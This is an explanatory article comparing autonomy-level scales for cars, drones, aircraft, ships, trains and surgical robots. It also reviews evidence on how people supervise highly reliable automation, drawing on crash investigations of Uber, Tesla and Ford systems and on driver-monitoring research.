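Her rule seems stricter than the text of J3016. The standard lets a Level 4 vehicle accept a remote driver when circumstances allow, provided that it doesn't need one to reach a safe state. In one of its examples, a Level 4 delivery vehicle parks itself after a fault, and a remote driver then takes it back to the yard. A more accurate test for Level 4 may be whether the car can still stop safely on its own if the connection drops.

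This reasoning is sound for classification, but it can make remote assistants seem less important than they are. If an assistant mistakes a bag of cement for an empty bag, the car may follow the advice and hit it. In August 2026 AVSC (2026), an industry consortium linked to SAE, published guidance on training and assessing remote assistants and on designing their screens. This guidance would hardly be needed if the assistants' judgement had no effect on safety. The level also doesn't show how often a car needs advice. A robotaxi that needs it at every roadworks and one that needs it once a month can both be at Level 4.

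SAE International's J3016 avoids the word "autonomous" partly because a system may depend on outside communication or cooperation for important functions. SAE would call such a system cooperative. A Level 4 taxi that needs this help may therefore do all of its own driving without being autonomous in SAE's sense.

### What a level leaves out

Feng and colleagues proposed determining a software agent's level by measuring how much help it needs. SAE International rejects that approach for cars, arguing that no complete set of tests could establish a feature's level. The manufacturer assigns the level, normally using its knowledge of the feature's design and testing. The level describes how the manufacturer intends the person and the system to share the work.

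Poor performance therefore doesn't automatically change the level. A Level 5 system stays at Level 5 even if it meets one road it can't manage. A prototype robotaxi designed for Level 4 is at Level 4 even while a test driver watches the road and intervenes. Classifying prototypes by their intended level keeps a product's classification stable during development, but a pedestrian crossing in front of the prototype might care more about whether the test driver is watching.

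Design intent also lets a very capable system stay at Level 2, because the criteria set minimum capabilities for each level but no maximum. Suppose the city system improves until its driver has to intervene only once a year. The feature would remain at Level 2 if the manufacturer still required supervision, perhaps because it doesn't trust the system to handle a rare event or prefers the driver to bear responsibility for crashes. Claiming too high a level is riskier. Wendling thinks a company that sold a Level 2 feature as Level 3 would face serious liability, and that its competitors would probably expose it.

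The level is also not a safety rating. J3016 sets no performance requirements, and SAE International says it would be wrong to call a feature unsafe because it meets the definition of Level 3 rather than Level 4. A higher level does not necessarily bring greater safety benefits either. Vezess' *Érdekes döntést hozott az ENSZ, a magyar autósokat is érintheti* (2026), a Hungarian news report, cites data from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety showing that emergency braking, a Level 0 feature, is effective, while adaptive cruise control combined with lane keeping, a Level 2 system, shows no significant reduction in crashes.

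The level numbers also don't track technical difficulty. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, although a Level 3 feature that copes with mixed traffic in bad weather is much harder to build. SAE International concedes that the levels merge two separate dimensions for simplicity, who does the driving and where the system works, and it recommends stating both. A passenger who hears that a shuttle is "Level 4 at low speed on this campus" learns most of what the classification can offer, and much more than from "Level 4" alone.

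### "Level 2+" and "Level 2++"

Companies have tried to show how capable their Level 2 systems are by adding a plus sign to the number. Kim and colleagues found the parts supplier ZF and the driving-technology company Mobileye promoting assisted-driving systems as "L2+". The label usually refers to hands-free systems and implies that they are close to Level 3.

In January 2026 a UN meeting in Geneva agreed rules for driver-assistance systems that start manoeuvres such as lane changes and overtaking, in some situations without separate approval from the driver. According to Vezess, the industry calls these systems "Level 2++". The rules allow hands-free driving only on motorways. The systems are still legally Level 2, and the driver must watch the road everywhere.

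J3016 recognizes neither label and rules out fractional levels such as 2.5. Wendling said in 2021 that "there is no such thing as Level 2-Plus". Her objection is sound, because a plus sign suggests that the driver has less to do when the duty to watch is the same. Still, the labels address a gap in the scale. Buyers can reasonably want to know whether a Level 2 car can only hold its lane or can cross a city, and they can't learn that from the number.

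Names can mislead buyers too. Kim and colleagues cite a 2019 finding that four out of ten vehicles used "pilot" in the name of a Level 2 function. They also cite research in which 92% of European consumers believed they could buy a self-driving car, before any car with a Level 3 system had reached the European market. The owner's manuals that Kim and colleagues examined for Level 2 systems, including Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise, used the manufacturers' own names for the systems and didn't mention the levels.

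### Classifying by what the user may do

An alternative is to start from the user's freedom:

| What the user may do | What the user must still do | Usual J3016 level |
|---|---|---|
| Leave some of the driving to the car, hands on the wheel | Watch the road and step in | 1 or 2 |
| Take hands off the wheel | Watch the road and step in | 2 |
| Take eyes off the road | Respond to a takeover request | 3 |
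| Travel with no driver | Nothing | 4 or 5 |

These phrases separate hands-on from hands-off systems, which J3016 doesn't do, and show drivers whether they may look away. But matching them one-to-one with the levels leads to mistakes. Kommersant pairs Level 1 with "hands on" and Level 2 with "hands off", although many Level 2 systems require hands on the wheel. Autotypos' *Τα «επίπεδα» που θα αλλάξουν δραματικά τον τρόπο που οδηγάμε*, a Greek guide for motorists, avoids this mistake by noting that only some Level 2 systems permit hands-free driving, and that a hands-free car still has a driver. "No driver" is also ambiguous, since J3016 allows a Level 3 vehicle with nobody in the driver's seat if a person elsewhere is ready to take over.

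Official bodies have made similar proposals. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, distinguishes assisted, automated and autonomous driving. BASt, whose scale SAE had adapted, used the same three modes in 2021 to explain automation to the public. In assisted driving the driver keeps full responsibility, in automated driving the driver must take back control when the system signals, and in autonomous driving the driver has no part in the driving.

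The European MEDIATOR project simplified the scale further by merging Levels 3 and 4. This seems like a mistake, because a user who knows only that the car is in the merged mode cannot tell whether it is safe to fall asleep.

Kim and colleagues suggest one detailed classification for experts, which records the operational design domain and the human role separately, and a few plain driving modes for the public. Their evidence for what people need is thin because it comes mainly from a three-hour workshop with seven experts in Europe. They also admit that a clearly better scheme is hard to find, and cite earlier research on naming the levels that found no optimal wording for Levels 2, 3 and 4.

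They argue that the numbers encourage people to treat the levels as a ranking. SAE International replies that the standard describes systems without ranking them. It says the levels are "nominal, rather than ordinal", so Level 4 is not better or more sophisticated than Level 2, and manufacturers need not introduce them in order. This is a convincing argument that higher levels are not better, but a less convincing one that the levels have no order, because the system takes over another part of the work at each step from Level 0 to Level 4. SAE International even lists "a step-wise progression through the levels" among the changes it made to the German scale. A buyer can correctly take a higher number to mean that the driver has less to do, but the number is no reason to think that the car is safer.

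## Levels for drones, aircraft, ships, trains and surgical robots

Other machines have numbered scales too, and several resemble J3016, but they were designed to answer different practical questions. Rail operators need to know which staff must be on the train, while shipowners need to know whether anyone must be aboard. The same number can therefore describe very different jobs for the person.

### Drones

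In 2003 NIST brought together government laboratories, military users and contractors to define autonomy for every kind of unmanned machine, whether it flies, drives or floats. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) presents the results. ALFUS scores a machine on three axes: the complexity of its missions, the difficulty of its environment and its independence from people. If independence were the only measure, a washing machine would count as highly autonomous because it runs unattended.

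Missions range from simple yes-or-no tasks to operations in which teams of machines plan together in real time. The easiest environments are static and simple. In the hardest, very few of the possible actions would work and there is hardly any margin for error. The human-independence axis runs from 0 to 10:

- **0:** A person operates the machine by remote control.
- **1 to 3:** The person makes the decisions and sets waypoints, and spends 66% to 95% of the time interacting with the machine.
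- **4 to 6:** The person sets tactical goals and approves the machine's decisions, which takes 36% to 65% of the time.
- **7 to 9:** The person sets strategic goals and the machine keeps them informed, which takes 6% to 35% of the time.
- **10:** The machine works by itself with almost no human interaction.

These axes closely resemble the goals, uncertainties and interventions in Antsaklis's later measure, but ALFUS can report them separately. Huang and colleagues ask whether scores of 5, 5 and 5 for mission, environment and independence are equivalent to 2, 5 and 8, or to 7, 2 and 6, which also add up to 15. They leave the question open but suspect that a single index oversimplifies. That seems right, because a machine with 2, 5 and 8 does easy work with little help, while one with 7, 2 and 6 does difficult work in a simple place and needs a person to approve its decisions.

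Averages can also mislead within one axis. A machine that perceives its surroundings poorly can't carry out complex tactics, however good its planning software is. Huang and colleagues suggest using the lower of the two scores in such a case.

Separate scores help in judging risk. Huang and colleagues propose that risk grows with the gap, on any axis, between what a mission demands and what the machine can do. Suppose a power-line drone flies with very little help and can handle an environment of difficulty 3, such as open farmland. If its owner sends it into a city centre of difficulty 7, its independence score stays the same, but the four-point gap on the environment axis indicates a higher risk.

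The percentages of time are a weaker part of the framework because they measure how busy a person is rather than how much control they have. An operator who takes two seconds to approve a closer pass may have more influence on the flight than one who watches the video feed for an hour. According to *Autonomy levels*, an online robotics guide, ALFUS also has no agreed way to break a mission into tasks and no standard scoring scales, so competing companies could give the same robot different scores.

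The guide also reproduces a simpler scale that the market research firm Drone Industry Insights published in 2019. It has six steps, like J3016. At step 0 the pilot controls everything. At step 1 the drone performs at least one function, such as keeping itself stable. At step 2 it can also hold its heading, altitude or position, but the pilot is still responsible for safety. At step 3 the drone follows a preloaded flight plan and can change course slightly to avoid a collision, with the pilot as the fallback. At step 4 it relies on duplicate systems instead of the pilot to stay safe, and at step 5 it also plans the flight.

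This scale covers flying and avoiding obstacles but not the job the drone is there to do. Two inspection drones could both be at step 3 even if one relies on a person to decide whether an insulator has cracked and the other relies on software. If a drone is armed, its step also doesn't show who decides to fire.

A higher autonomy level doesn't guarantee better performance either. *Autonomy levels* describes one model that gives two drones operating unaided the same level, even if one succeeds and the other fails its whole mission. Another model predicts the best performance a machine could achieve on a given mission at a given level, and in that model performance can fall as autonomy rises.

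### Aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much authority it has. In guidance from March 2024, EASA set out these classes:

- **Level 1, assistance:** The AI helps a person take in information (1A) or choose what to do (1B). The person makes every decision and carries out every action.
- **Level 2, human-AI teaming:** The AI can choose and carry out actions, but the person oversees it and can override it at any time. At 2A the division of tasks is fixed in advance. At 2B the person and the AI can change it as they go.
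- **Level 3, advanced automation:** The AI has full authority to decide and act. At 3A a person monitors it remotely, and at 3B it has no supervision.

An EASA (2026) summary for regulators in Asia and the Pacific adds a Level 0 for AI that gathers and analyses information without any link to a decision.

In EASA's example of Level 2B, the AI manages speed during a descent, using the throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot manages attitude and trim. Either can do a given task, but not both at once, so the pilot leaves the throttle alone. At Level 2 in a car, by contrast, the system does all the steering and speed control while the driver watches.

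The 2024 guidance applies to machine learning, so a conventional autopilot has no EASA level, even though it can hold a course for hours. The levels also don't measure how bad a failure would be. Aviation engineers grade that separately, and EASA said it would initially refuse machine learning in components at the two highest grades of criticality. An AI that just advises the pilot could therefore face stricter limits than one that acts by itself, if only the advisory system's errors could bring down the aircraft.

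None of this was binding by September 2026. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which work with them. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the public comment period closed in March 2026, EASA had yet to publish its responses, and a second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

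In June EASA (2026) released draft guidance that covers Level 3 for the first time, including operations where the responsible person is remote or absent, and took comments until 12 August. In its summary for regulators, EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and suggests asking whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones.

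### Ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, used four degrees of autonomy when it began reviewing its rules in 2018. At degree one, seafarers on board run the ship with automated processes and decision support, and some processes may sometimes run unsupervised. At degree two, people elsewhere control the ship, but seafarers are on board. At degree three, people control the ship remotely with no seafarers on board. At degree four, the ship's operating system makes the decisions itself. A ship can change degree during a voyage.

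The degrees combine where the people are with how much the machine decides, so a ship with a higher degree can be under closer human control than one with a lower degree. For example, someone ashore could steer a degree three ship all day, while a degree one ship might hold its course automatically with an officer checking on it.

In May 2026 the IMO adopted a safety code for autonomous ships, the first international framework for them according to Schuler (2026), *IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships*. MarineLink's *IMO Adopts Global Code for Autonomous Ships* describes much the same range as the four degrees, from automation with a crew on board to ships that decide independently, but doesn't number the levels. The code covers both remotely operated and autonomous ships, even those with a crew on board, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's analysis of an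 advanced draft, *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*.

The IMO's safety code for autonomous ships took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary. The IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* explains that the code applies to cargo ships and is meant to provide the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. Ships that use it must still comply with the main convention on safety at sea. The IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026).

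The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026), which reviews a draft from February, shows how much work a crew does besides steering. Without a crew, the anchor winch has to work automatically or by remote control in an emergency, and another ship has to be able to attach a tow line in rough seas with nobody on deck to catch it. The draft also requires the navigation system to monitor everything needed for safe navigation, but doesn't yet require it to interpret sound signals or radio calls, which most such systems can't do.

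For now, most plans for autonomous ships keep people involved. Kei (2026), a vice president at ABS, which classifies ships, writes in *MASS Momentum* that the industry's focus is moving from fully unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported ones. He describes autonomy as a continuum that still relies on people on board or ashore.

### Trains

Railways count what the staff on the train still have to do. An international standard for urban railways defines five grades of automation:

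- **Grade 0:** The driver runs the train on sight, with no automation.
- **Grade 1:** The driver starts and stops the train, works the doors and handles emergencies. A protection system guards against missed signals.
- **Grade 2:** The train runs itself from station to station. A driver in the cab closes the doors, watches the track and deals with emergencies, as on London's Victoria line.
- **Grade 3:** The train has no driver, but an attendant on board works the doors and drives in an emergency, as on London's Docklands Light Railway.
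- **Grade 4:** The train needs no staff on board, as on the Dubai Metro and Vancouver's SkyTrain.

Rail operators sometimes need something between two grades. Under Japan's unofficial grade 2.5, an attendant in the cab watches for obstacles and makes emergency stops, in addition to the duties of a grade 3 attendant. The Amsterdam Metro runs at grade 2 with a driver, but its trains can turn round at the end of the line at grade 4.

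SkyTrain has carried passengers without drivers since the 1980s, decades before robotaxis did. It runs on fixed rails, with a signalling system that tracks the trains and a separate protection system that keeps them apart. Tunnels, fences and raised tracks keep most people and vehicles off the line, and many unattended lines also have doors along the platform edge.

The safety of this arrangement depends on its barriers. In May 2023 a construction crane fell onto a metro line in Taichung, Taiwan, while a driverless train was stopped nearby. Attendants alerted the control centre, but applying the emergency brakes remotely would have taken 20 seconds, and the train set off and hit the crane.

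### Surgical robots

In 2017, Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed six levels for medical robots in *Science Robotics*. At level 0 the robot only follows the surgeon's movements. At level 1 the surgeon stays in continuous control while the robot gives physical guidance, for example by resisting when an instrument gets close to a blood vessel. At level 2 the robot carries out a task that the surgeon starts and monitors. The surgeon might mark where a row of stitches should go and let the robot sew them.

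At level 3 the robot works out a strategy, and the surgeon selects or approves it. At level 4 it makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision, and at level 5 it performs an entire operation alone. The higher levels therefore require medical judgement as well as movement, so a robot that stitches more neatly than any surgeon is still at level 2 if it can't work out a strategy for the operation.

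### What "Level 3" means in each field

Some of these scales don't explicitly define who monitors the system or who provides the fallback, so several entries below are inferred from the person's role in the scale.

| Scale | Who acts at Level 3 | Who watches at Level 3 | Who provides the fallback at Level 3 | First level that needs nobody on standby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (J3016, 0–5) | Car | Car | Person, on request | 4 |
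| Unmanned machines (ALFUS human independence, 0–10) | Machine, between waypoints set by a person | Mostly a person | Person | 10 |
| Drones (0–5) | Drone, following a preloaded plan | Drone, which usually also alerts the pilot | Pilot | 4 |
| AI in aviation (EASA, 0–3) | AI | Remote person at 3A, AI at 3B | Remote person at 3A, AI at 3B | 3B |
| Ships (IMO, 1–4) | Person ashore | Person ashore | Person ashore, with emergency systems on the ship | 4 |
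| Trains (0–4) | Train, apart from the doors | Train and signalling system | Attendant on board | 4, on the train itself |
| Surgical robots (0–5) | Robot, after the surgeon approves its strategy | Surgeon | Surgeon | 5 |

Depending on the scale, the person at Level 3 may be answering emails in a car, steering a ship from an office or standing over a patient. At EASA's Level 3B, there may be no such person. The drone scale is the closest to J3016 in structure. Train grades match J3016 only loosely, and charts comparing the two put grade 3 opposite both Level 3 and Level 4. Anyone writing a rule for several kinds of machine would do better to specify who acts, who watches and who provides the fallback than a level number.

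In the last column, "nobody on standby" means only that the machine can stay safe without a person, as a robotaxi that gets remote assistance can. An unattended metro still has a control centre, and Cyprus Mail reports that under the new code a ship's master remains responsible even when not on board.

### Why some fields have gone further

Comparing metros with main-line trains shows how much a controlled environment matters. Both run on rails and can stop, but a main line may have level crossings, fallen trees and freight trains. Unattended metros are now routine, while full automation on main lines is still largely limited to research and trials. In October 2021, a trial in Hamburg ran an automated train on tracks shared with ordinary traffic.

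Remote control makes up two of the four degrees for ships but has no level of its own in J3016, partly because operators have more time to respond at sea. On the open sea, an operator ashore may have many minutes to study another ship's course and turn away, while a remote driver on a city street may have only a second or two, part of which is lost to video delay. There is much less time to respond in a crowded harbour, so a ship's crew might reasonably leave it under remote control in mid-ocean and take over near the port.

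A controlled environment and ample time aren't enough to make removing the crew safe if the machine can't stop safely. Airliners fly in airspace that controllers manage closely, and at cruising height the crew often has minutes to deal with a fault, yet airlines still put two pilots on board. A metro train's fallback after a fault can be as simple as braking. An aircraft's fallback has to keep flying, find a runway and land, possibly with damaged controls, so it needs almost every ability of the normal system even though something has already failed. Plans for airliners with a single pilot face the same difficulty.

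A small drone flies in the same air as an airliner, but it can often hover or land in a field if something goes wrong. That makes it a better candidate for high autonomy, at least away from crowds. A car can stop almost anywhere, although other traffic may hit it. A ship can stop its engines but then drifts, which is why the draft code emphasizes anchors and tow lines.

Even for trains, stopping doesn't always end the danger. In 2021, the main and backup control computers of a train in Kuala Lumpur both failed, and the train stopped. A driver who came to take it to the depot drove it in the wrong direction and hit another train, injuring 213 people. Because of the computer failure, the protection system could no longer detect the train and didn't intervene.

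Surgery is difficult on all three counts. Patients' bodies vary, tissue moves as the surgeon cuts it, and a bleeding artery may leave very little time to react. A robot can freeze its instruments at once, but somebody must still be able to finish the operation.

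## Supervising a machine that rarely fails

Several of these scales include levels at which a person watches while the machine does the work. The driver of a Level 2 car does this, as does a drone operator who can veto a closer pass. Supervising tends to get harder as the machine improves, because people pay less attention to something that almost always works. It still looks easy, since the machine seldom needs help.

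### Why watching is hard

A person watching a machine can fail in several ways. The vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's attention during a long watch for a rare event. Complacency means checking a machine too little because it has worked well so far. People lose situation awareness when they no longer know what is happening around the machine or what it will do next. Their skills also fade if they stop practising them.

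*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains how these problems arise in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. If designers think operators are unreliable, they automate as much of the operators' work as possible. The operators are then left with whatever the designers couldn't automate, which often includes emergencies.

Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments from 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

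Fading skill makes the problem worse. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. An experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner again. They also take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who has to step in suddenly can't prepare this way.

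Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift or practise on a simulator. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice at work. This advice is hard to apply to private cars, whose owners mostly get no training in supervising them. The half-hour limit on attention may not apply to cars either, since a driver on a motorway has more to look at than an operator at a quiet control panel.

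### Evidence from experiments

In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the degrees within each experiment, using the stages and levels of Parasuraman and colleagues, and checked whether people did better or worse as automation increased. Their measure, Kendall's tau, runs from −1 (always worse) through 0 (no relation) to +1 (always better). For workload, a negative value means people reported less of it as automation increased.

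| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |

Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation helped people while it worked but left them worse off when it failed. They found no middle level that gave the benefit without the harm. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance.

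The trade-off was sharpest when automation went from helping people understand a situation to choosing what to do about it. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues therefore recommend keeping people involved in decisions wherever a breakdown would be serious. Under that advice, a drone should ask its operator before each closer pass. A Level 2 car crosses the same boundary whenever it decides to brake or steer.

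The direction of the results is more trustworthy than their size. The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. In their reply to Kaber's criticism of research on levels, Jamieson and Skraaning call the selection of studies reasonable but doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces.

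### When reliability stops helping

A simple model shows how inattention can cancel out better engineering:

unhandled failures per km = failures needing a person per km × probability that the person misses one

The figures below are invented.

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures needing a person | 1 per 1,000 km | 1 per 10,000 km | 1 per 100,000 km |
| Chance that the driver misses one | 1% | 50% | 50% |
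| Unhandled failures | 1 per 100,000 km | 1 per 20,000 km | 1 per 200,000 km |

A driver who covers 15,000 km a year with the system on would have to step in about 15 times a year in car A, but only about once every seven years in car C. The driver of car C may well have stopped watching. Although car C is a hundred times as reliable as car A, it only halves the harm.

Car B is ten times as reliable as car A but has five times as many unhandled failures. Greater reliability reduces unhandled failures only if the improvement is larger than the rise in the driver's chance of missing a failure. When that chance starts at 1%, it can rise at most a hundredfold, so even a sleeping driver could not make car C worse than car A. The danger is greatest when a system is reliable enough that the driver stops watching but still needs the driver to catch its failures.

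The model treats all failures as equally harmful, although missing a faded lane marking matters less than missing a stopped lorry. Its second number is also hard to measure. A manufacturer can count how often drivers intervene, but a failure that a driver misses may go unrecorded unless it ends in a crash.

### What drivers do with Level 2 systems

More drivers are likely to end up supervising systems that rarely fail. S&P Global reports that BMW is withdrawing its Level 3 system and that Mercedes-Benz is expected to do the same. It forecasts much faster growth for advanced Level 2 systems up to 2030.

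*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combines 41 studies, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. Drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things when a Level 2 system was on, but their mental workload did not differ significantly from when they drove manually. The workload results conflict across studies, so the average may hide increases in some conditions and decreases in others.

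Drivers who look away can lose track of the situation. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of earlier research, found that drivers who did other tasks under automation had worse situation awareness than in manual driving.

*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week field trial of volunteers driving Volvos with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. CarSifu's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* gives the number of volunteers as 29. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that they were much more likely to check their phones, eat or do similar things with Pilot Assist on than when driving unassisted. Some became more distracted as the month went on, while others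 were distracted from the start. One of the three groups was distracted for more than 30% of the time it used the system, according to IIHS.

The groups had only about ten people each, and drivers who can choose when to turn on a system may choose easy roads. Still, an earlier trial of Pilot Assist found similar results. After a month, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

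Some drivers may also misjudge what the system can do. In a survey of owners, users of General Motors' Super Cruise were the most likely to say that an activity they considered unsafe with the system off was safe with it on. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* suggests that design and marketing contributed, since television advertisements for Super Cruise showed drivers clapping along to a song.

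### Whether Level 2 systems prevent crashes

Distraction would matter less if the systems prevented enough crashes to make up for it, but the US insurers' road safety institute (IIHS, 2024) found no clear evidence that partial automation reduces crashes. Adaptive cruise control could plausibly help, because drivers who use it stay farther behind the car ahead and change lanes less often.

Its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, compared insurance claims for Nissan and BMW cars with different equipment. Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles. Adding Nissan's Level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist, brought no further reduction. For BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017, the reduction was 13% with warning and emergency braking, and 25% when the car also had adaptive cruise control.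 Adding the Level 2 system brought no statistically significant further reduction.

Insurance claims include many low-speed bumps, which could hide a benefit on motorways. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore examined police reports from 17 states, counting only the kinds of crash that Level 2 systems might prevent. At first the result favoured automation. Compared with Rogues without any crash avoidance features, the rate of front-to-rear crashes was:

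- 49% lower with collision warning and emergency braking
- 54% lower with adaptive cruise control as well
- 62% lower with ProPILOT Assist

However, the apparent benefit of ProPILOT Assist was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use it. The difference was also greatest in the dark, and Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good headlights. Cicchino concluded that something other than the automation explained the reduction. She found no significant effect of BMW's system on lane departure crashes.

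Neither dataset records whether the system was on at the time of a crash. The cars are also fairly old, and newer systems may do better. LeBlanc and colleagues (2023) found that Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with Super Cruise on than when driving manually in similar conditions. But hard braking is only a rough guide to crash risk, and a driver who misses a hazard doesn't brake for it.

The evidence therefore shows neither a benefit from Level 2 systems nor an overall increase in crashes. The case for emergency braking is much stronger. In March 2026 the Highway Loss Data Institute reported 13% fewer property damage claims for cars with it, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). Emergency braking helps when a driver has stopped paying attention, and it gives drivers little reason to pay less attention.

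### The Tempe crash and the Tesla investigations

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat to watch the road and intervene if needed. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its report on the crash in 2019.

The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software kept reclassifying her, never identified her as a pedestrian and never predicted her path correctly. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency action, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. The employee had been looking at a phone for much of the trip and looked up about a second before impact. The investigators concluded that an attentive person would probably have had time to avoid the crash or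 reduce its severity.

The investigators named the employee's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for failing to guard against complacency. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one a few months earlier. It had recordings that could have revealed distracted employees but rarely checked them, so having a person in the car did little for safety.

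In August 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system sold to the public, after a series of crashes into stopped emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update that added warnings and controls. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, having found 59 crashes in which the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before the crash, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten. NHTSA judged the system's checks on driver engagement too weak for how freely drivers could use it. It then opened a second investigation into whether the recall had worked, partly because updated cars had continued to crash.

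NHTSA has also investigated Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable Level 2 system. In October 2024 it began investigating crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. In October 2025 it opened another investigation, covering about 2.9 million cars, into reports that cars had run red lights or entered oncoming lanes. These cases differ from the emergency vehicle crashes because even an attentive driver may have only a moment to stop a car that suddenly pulls out through a red light.

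### How driver monitoring works

Driver monitoring systems try to keep the driver's chance of missing a failure low. A typical system works in four steps:

1. **Hands:** A sensor measures the small forces that the driver's hands apply to the steering wheel. It can't tell where the driver is looking, and a weight attached to the wheel may fool it.
2. **Gaze:** A camera near the steering wheel tracks the driver's head and eyes, and software estimates where the driver is looking.
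3. **Warnings:** If the driver seems inattentive for too long, the car shows a message, then adds sounds or vibration.
4. **Slowing and lock-out:** If the driver still doesn't respond, some cars slow down and stop the driver from using the system again for a time.

In its safety ratings, IIHS expects a car to give alerts of two kinds, such as visible and audible, within 10 seconds when a driver stops paying attention. Before 20 seconds, the car should add a third kind or start to slow down. When a test driver looked away and held a block in both hands, Lexus's Teammate gave its first alerts after 4 seconds and began an emergency slowdown after 16, according to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*. Ford's systems also met these requirements.

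Two fatal crashes in 2024 exposed weaknesses in Ford's approach. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary cars in San Antonio and Philadelphia at over 110 km/h. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked, and three people died.

In San Antonio, the driver spent only one of the last five seconds looking at the road. He looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. At about 33 metres per second, the car travelled more than 50 metres during his longest look at the screen. BlueCruise gave a warning only after five seconds of continuous looking away, and each glance at the road restarted the count, so the software classed him as attentive.

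The need for a watchful driver was also predictable. Ford had designed the adaptive cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph (105 km/h), because false alarms could make it brake suddenly for a sign or bridge. The owner's manual didn't specifically mention this. Ford told investigators that it did not expect current emergency braking systems to respond reliably in such conditions.

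The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol, speeding through roadworks and probably using a phone. The camera showed her facing forward with a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators put another driver in the same position in an identical model and asked him to look at a phone held at the top of the wheel, and the system recorded him as looking through the windscreen.

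Stricter tests would address both weaknesses. For a top rating, Euro NCAP requires a system to warn a driver who looks away for more than 3 seconds at a time, and to detect when a driver looks away for a total of 10 seconds within any 30. The driver must look at the road for 2 seconds to reset the count. The system must also detect a phone held near the top of the wheel. The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds, so a system that met these requirements would probably have warned him more often.

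More warnings might not have saved anyone, because a driver can look up at a warning and then stop watching again. The San Antonio driver received two warnings, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and went back to the screen after both.

Drivers also learn how to stop the system's warnings. In a month-long study, 14 people new to Autopilot drove more than 19,300 km with it and triggered 3,858 warnings, CarSifu reports, or about one every five kilometres. They usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel. IIHS says that many quickly learned the timing of the warnings. Fewer warnings escalated as the study went on. A manufacturer could mistake that trend for better attention in its data, even if drivers had only become better at stopping the warnings.

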